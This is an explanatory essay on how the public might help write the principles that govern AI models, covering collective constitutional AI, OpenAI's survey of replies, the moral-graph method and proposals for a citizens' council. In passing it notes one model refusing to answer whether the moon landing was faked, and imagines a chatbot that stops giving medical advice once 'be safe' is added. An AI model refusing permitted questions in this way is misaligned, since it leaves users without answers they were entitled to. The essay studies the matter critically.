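In *constitutional AI*, a language model writes pairs of replies and picks the better one in each pair according to a written principle. Engineers train on these choices much as they would on the choices of human annotators. Changing the principles changes the choices, so a developer could have other people write the principles without changing the training method.

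In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project sought public input into the written principles of an AI model, as described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). They recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

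Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. After the researchers removed duplicates, insults and nonsense, 275 remained. They also removed requests that could not be implemented through a constitution, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

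Software then sorted the participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement *s* got a score for *group-aware consensus*, the product of the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | first group) × P(agree with s | second group)

Suppose the first group contains 65% of the participants and the second 35%:

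| Statement | First group agrees | Second group agrees | Everyone | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 70% | **88%** | 0.69 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | **0.74** |

X would come first in a simple count of votes, but Y scores higher on the product, for the same reason that Nash welfare favours balanced shares. Community Notes similarly looks for notes that both camps find helpful.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They matched that number because they had not adapted the training method and wanted a document of similar length and density. The cutoff was a score of 0.723, so X would have been below it and Y above it. A statement needed about 85% agreement in each of the two groups. If the software had found four groups, a statement with 85% agreement in each would have scored only 0.52.

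Chance also affected which statements were selected. Nobody voted on all 275. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement got about 139, of which about 49 came from the smaller group. An estimate of 85% agreement from 49 votes can easily be wrong by five percentage points, which is enough to put a statement on the wrong side of the cutoff.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They kept the changes small so that the document would still be the participants' own.

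### Agreement and majority rule

Participants agreed more than one might expect. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. Some of this agreement was easy to reach, because few people will vote against a value like respect and the statements did not include what to give up for it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

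*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern. The scoring formula partly answers this objection. A statement that nobody in one group accepts scores zero, however popular it is in the other, so the smaller group had something close to a veto. Each member of the smaller group also had more influence than a member of the larger one, because one vote changes the percentage more in a small group.

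But this protects only a minority that is large and distinctive enough for the software to identify as a group. A few dozen blind participants, for example, would probably have been split between the two groups, and could have been outvoted in both on every statement that mattered to them. The public's constitution did place more emphasis on people with disabilities than Anthropic's, because other participants supported the idea.

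### How the trained models differed

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the human comparisons used to train both models to be helpful. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

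| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Rating for helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Rating for harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and picked the reply they preferred. They use the Elo scale from chess, where a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant. The paper also calls the same figures "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it is unclear which model the difference favours.

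The clearest difference was in social bias. On a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them, the public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. Its answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political range, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often. That tendency may also explain part of the lower bias, since declining to judge is the right response when a question lacks the necessary information.

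The public's model declined to answer on tax policy, but when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists accept that the landing was real. The other model refused to answer the moon landing question. Someone who wants an objective chatbot would probably welcome both of the public model's responses.

These results fit the differences between the documents, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate this. Huang and colleagues also trained only one model on each document, so we don't know how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. The experiment does show that a developer can replace its own principles with the public's without making a model noticeably less capable.

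### OpenAI's survey of replies

People who agree that a chatbot should be impartial may still disagree about its actual answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that avoided this problem by asking about particular replies. The study recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably differ, and gave reasons.

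Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI gave the document to a language model and had it rank the same replies. This *Model Spec Ranker* agreed with people about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of replies, random guessing would have agreed 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

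The 80% figure measures agreement with one language model's reading of the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the document leaves much open and that a different model might rank the replies differently. The ranking model's earlier training on human preferences may also have influenced how it read the document. If so, its rankings could match participants' because it had learned similar preferences, even where the document gave no answer.

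OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but a researcher could not read the responses of a million people.

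OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed some, and rejected others as impractical or contrary to its principles. It was less willing to change rules that rank high in the document's hierarchy of instructions.

OpenAI's reasons for caution deserve some weight. A participant who prefers a persuasive political message to a refusal is judging one message, but the company also has to consider what happens if campaigners order a million, each written for a particular voter. People who ranked replies containing erotica were not asked to consider how well the software can recognise children. Participants might well accept a stricter rule after hearing these arguments, but OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to them to find out.

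The study also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. The company could therefore use the results to correct itself where most people thought it was wrong, but not to settle a dispute between, say, Kenyan and Dutch participants about what a chatbot may joke about.

In Anthropic's experiment, the votes largely determined the text, but that text applied only to a research model. OpenAI decided what to do with its participants' answers, which could influence a document that applies to its products.

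### From opinions to values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) doubt that votes on slogans or rankings of replies capture what people care about. They list statements from the Polis exercise, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can agree with the second statement but want the AI to do opposite things.

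In their alternative, a value is a criterion that someone uses to make choices and that is not merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend will check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects what she cares about. Their method therefore asks people what they pay attention to when they choose.

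In one study, a chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, selected to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask an AI system: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used. The chatbot then asked what the system should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what the slogan was meant to protect. It could also ask participants for a story from their own lives or about someone they admired.

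The interviewer then wrote a *values card* with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit until it seemed right. One card about honesty might list wording that prevents misunderstanding, while another might list whether you believe what you are saying. The people who held these two values would both have voted for "honesty" on Polis. On abortion, one card's criterion was whether the system could encourage the girl to make her own choice, and another's was whether it could help her find people with more life experience to talk to. These criteria are compatible, although the people who hold them may vote for opposing parties. The researchers report that 97% of participants produced a card.

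### The moral graph

Because the cards alone do not determine which value a system should use, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which values were *wiser* than others in a given situation. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B if she no longer needs B once she has learned to choose by A. This may be because A clarifies what mattered about B all along, or because it balances B against something else that matters, as when a doctor learns to combine honesty with tact.

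People find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the situation. After they merged duplicates, the resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

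To find the best value for a situation, they used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages. Imagine a traveller who starts at a random value and usually follows an arrow to a wiser one, but sometimes jumps to a random value instead. A value's score is the share of time the traveller spends there. In an invented graph for the parent, three values each have an arrow to "keep a steady routine", which has an arrow to "find out why he avoids the work". If the traveller follows an arrow 85% of the time, the usual setting, and jumps at random from a value that has none, the scores are:

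| Value | Arrows pointing to it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Insist on obedience | 0 | 9% |
| Protect his marks | 0 | 9% |
| Keep the house calm | 0 | 9% |
| Keep a steady routine | **3** | 34% |
| Find out why he avoids the work | 1 | **38%** |

The last value wins with a single arrow because that arrow comes from a highly rated value. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend someone better suited than themselves, then asking those people in turn. They hope this method can identify knowledge held by a few people that an ordinary vote would miss.

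The researchers found some evidence for this in the abortion question. In sixty conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value they described most often was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of those conversations. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly by direct votes. However, this is one value on one question, and people who have faced a decision are not necessarily experts on how a chatbot should discuss it.

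Most participants liked the process, and 89.1% felt it had represented them well. Participants were also shown their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. The method also scored higher than two Polis exercises on every relevant question the researchers asked. But an attentive interview is pleasant in itself, so these answers may reflect the conversation as much as the graph.

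Another test had a more doubtful result. The researchers offered participants a mixture of cards written for their own question and for the other two, and participants accepted both kinds about 38% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that values carry over to new situations. But if cards about parenting suit a question about rioters equally well, they may be too general, which is the fault the researchers found with constitutions.

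### Can anyone judge "wiser" impartially?

GPT-4 interviewed the participants, wrote the cards, suggested which values might improve on others, and wrote the stories. A story about a stern father who learns to listen makes listening look wise, but GPT-4 could have made firmness look wise by writing about an indulgent father who learns to be firm. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method may pass on the language model's bias and that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by giving one group of participants the story and another group its reverse. If majorities in both groups saw a gain in wisdom, the arrows would reflect how the stories were told.

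The graph contained only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when they calculated the scores. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cycle can appear only if the language model proposes the steps that form it, and the model proposed steps that it judged plausible.

Klingefjord and colleagues reply to the charge of partiality that they ask only whether a particular change would be an improvement in a particular situation, without appealing to a theory of what is good. People often recognise such improvements in their own lives, and a participant who thinks a story is wrong can say so. Participants who began with highly ideological answers were also no less likely than others to say that their values expressed what they cared about.

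The last point matters because the method might otherwise seem to recast conservative or radical opinions as therapeutic ones. Even so, a card may omit part of what someone believes. "Abortion is murder" is a claim about what is right, and a card about helping the girl talk to her elders does not contain that claim. Someone who starts with it may sincerely endorse the card and still object to the reply that a chatbot produces from it.

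Majority rule also decides which arrows are included. Each of 500 people judged three stories, so the 100 arrows rest on an average of at most 15 judgements each, and fewer if some stories failed to win a majority. In about 4% of cases, participants disagreed irreconcilably and the researchers left the arrow out. The system would then have to use its own judgement or some other rule, such as a vote. The researchers expect the method to fail in real struggles for power, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They claim robustness only against sincere people who repeat slogans, and have not tested the method against people who lie to the interviewer. Campaigners who knew about PageRank could also concentrate on the few comparisons near the top.

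### The case for giving values a structure

Edelman, Klingefjord and Lowe later used the moral graph as an example in a wider programme. Edelman and colleagues criticise both preferences as a target and "values-as-text", the practice of writing down principles without committing to a view of what a value or a norm is. They give constitutional AI and the Model Spec as examples of values-as-text.

In one example, a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, and the chatbot's constitution includes an instruction to be helpful. Giving the answers would help him pass, refusing might help him learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers might do some of both. The instruction doesn't specify which response to give, so the chatbot relies on patterns in its training data and may respond differently next time. If a developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, nobody can predict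 how this will affect the other principles, and the chatbot might stop giving any medical advice.

They propose *thick models of value*, which, like a grammar, limit the form of a value without dictating its content. Such a model might accept as a value only what someone considers part of living well, or as a norm only a rule that a community actually practises. It might also require that a value or norm prove useful from many points of view, or that a new one improve on an old one in a way its holders can recognise. The moral graph uses the first and last of these requirements.

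The programme extends to institutions as well as software. A person wants closeness to her friends, but a social network records this as time spent on the site, the company reports it as daily users, and investors see revenue. Even a recommendation system that perfectly served the company would serve her badly. If each level kept a record of what she wanted and why, managers and regulators could notice when she wasn't getting it. They would still need a reason to act, and better records do not remove a company's interest in revenue.

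General principles can still be useful, although the criticism that they are vague is convincing. *C3AI* describes earlier research in which a few general principles about what is good for humanity made assistants relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control. Values cards are also text, so a language model still has to decide what "ways to support her" means in a given conversation, but they give it more detail and describe the situation in which each card applies. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. As of their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues had not trained a model on their graph, so they could not say whether people would like talking to one.

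### Who writes the rules in 2026

Developers still write the principles for their AI models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI's Model Spec combines background values with explicit rules and has grown substantially since its first version in 2024. OpenAI revises it as its models become more capable and as it learns from their use and from public comments. The company presents collective alignment as one of the feedback mechanisms it is investing in. The public can criticise the document, and OpenAI says it listens, but the public has no vote on the contents.

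Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, writes that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or the equivalent documents at other leading companies. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, is more hopeful. He previously worked at Meta, which held public forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Several companies have since joined this effort, which asks people around the world how companies should design AI. Rose wants the public to set values and priorities and experts to work out how to implement them. The two accounts are compatible because a company can consult thousands of people without having to act on what they say.

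Rose's division of labour is appealing but hard to maintain, because decisions that seem technical can also involve values. One example is deciding how much evidence of suicidal intent a model needs before it interrupts a conversation. Whoever sets that threshold has to weigh annoying many people who are in no danger against missing some who are.

A company has some good reasons to keep the final decision on its model's principles. It knows more about misuse than a survey participant does, and it will get the blame if a rule causes harm. These reasons justify letting it reject a proposal, but not without explanation. OpenAI published its participants' answers as a dataset, so outsiders can at least look for popular views that the company did not adopt.

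### A council chosen by lot

Frazier proposes a stronger mechanism for the United States, which he calls a People's AI Constitution Council. A hundred citizens, chosen at random to represent the country, would serve for two years after three months of training. They would pick three constitutions rather than draft their own, choosing from proposals by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test how models trained on each proposal behaved and warn the council about gaps and risks. The chosen constitutions would stand for two years, but the center could call the council back to consider amendments if advances in AI made one of them inadequate.

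Companies could ignore the council, but to sell to the federal government they would have to train a model on one of the three constitutions. Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative business, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same standard. The requirement would bind developers more firmly than any survey has. But they could still sell models trained on other principles to everyone else, so people who use a free chatbot at home would be the least protected.

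The council addresses some objections to the earlier experiments. Members would have months to learn and argue, whereas Polis users voted on statements one after another. Members could also see how a trained model behaves before choosing its principles. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls can indicate only broadly how people would judge different proposals for regulation. A randomly selected council is also harder for companies to pack than one whose members volunteer or stand for election.

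But whoever trains the members and supplies the options has great influence. Under Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would prepare the training material. Companies would also have the money and data to write the most polished proposals, while a tenants' association would struggle to write a technically sound one and collect 100,000 signatures for it. It would help to require that the trainers include critics of the industry, and to fund technical assistance for public proposals.

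Frazier leaves open how the members would vote, and the choice of rule could decide who gains. Suppose 52 members want cautious models and 48 want permissive ones. If every member votes for three constitutions and the three with the most votes win, the 52 can choose all three. A method like the one for writing slates of statements would give each third of the council roughly one constitution, so the 48 would get at least one they liked. But the companies would then choose among the three. If two were cautious and one was permissive, most companies might pick the permissive one, and the council's majority would have little effect.

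Control over the options is a problem in the experiments too. Huang and colleagues doubt that the 21 statements they started with had much influence among the total of 275, and any participant could add another. OpenAI's participants could only judge prompts and replies that the company had chosen, and OpenAI admits that its selection shaped their answers. None of these exercises covered whether a company should release a model at all, or who it should sell one to. Huang and colleagues warn that consulting people about a model's principles could distract from such decisions.

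### Which public?

In *Who is the public?*, written after a workshop she organised at Berkeley, Dai (2026) asks whom researchers mean when they invite public feedback on AI. They might mean the people who use a system, the people who answer surveys about it, or anyone with something to report.

Users know what a system does in practice. Dai has studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which reveal topics that users care about and that a questionnaire might miss. Records of conversations show how people use a chatbot, but not why they asked or what happened afterwards. These records also leave out people affected by somebody else's use of AI, such as a teacher who marks essays that a chatbot wrote, or a job applicant whose letter a chatbot rejected.

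Researchers can ask survey participants more precise questions and select participants to match a population. But matching people by age and income does not make them typical in other ways. Dai notes that academic studies usually offer at most $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Participants at her workshop were unsure how this affects who takes part. The filter in the Polis experiment raises a similar doubt. Huang and colleagues defended it by citing a finding that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023. By that measure, the filter could have excluded up to 42% of adults, including many who would later encounter AI without choosing to.

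Results can depend on whether a company asks its users or the wider population. Dai describes polls presented at the workshop in which AI experts and Claude users were mostly positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was mostly negative. A company that asked only its users would hear far less opposition. A national sample is also limited, because Huang and colleagues' 1,002 Americans could not speak for users of the same models in India or Kenya. OpenAI's sample of about 1,000 people covered 19 countries, which left only a few dozen people in most of them.

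If anyone can report a problem, nobody has to decide in advance whose input counts. A report could come from a patient who received dangerous advice but would never have been recruited for a survey. But a thousand reports are not enough to tell whether a problem affects one user in ten or one in a million, and organised groups can submit thousands of them, much as the pranksters coordinated their messages to Tay. Reports seem best for discovering harms, and random samples for estimating how many people experience them or would support a rule against them.
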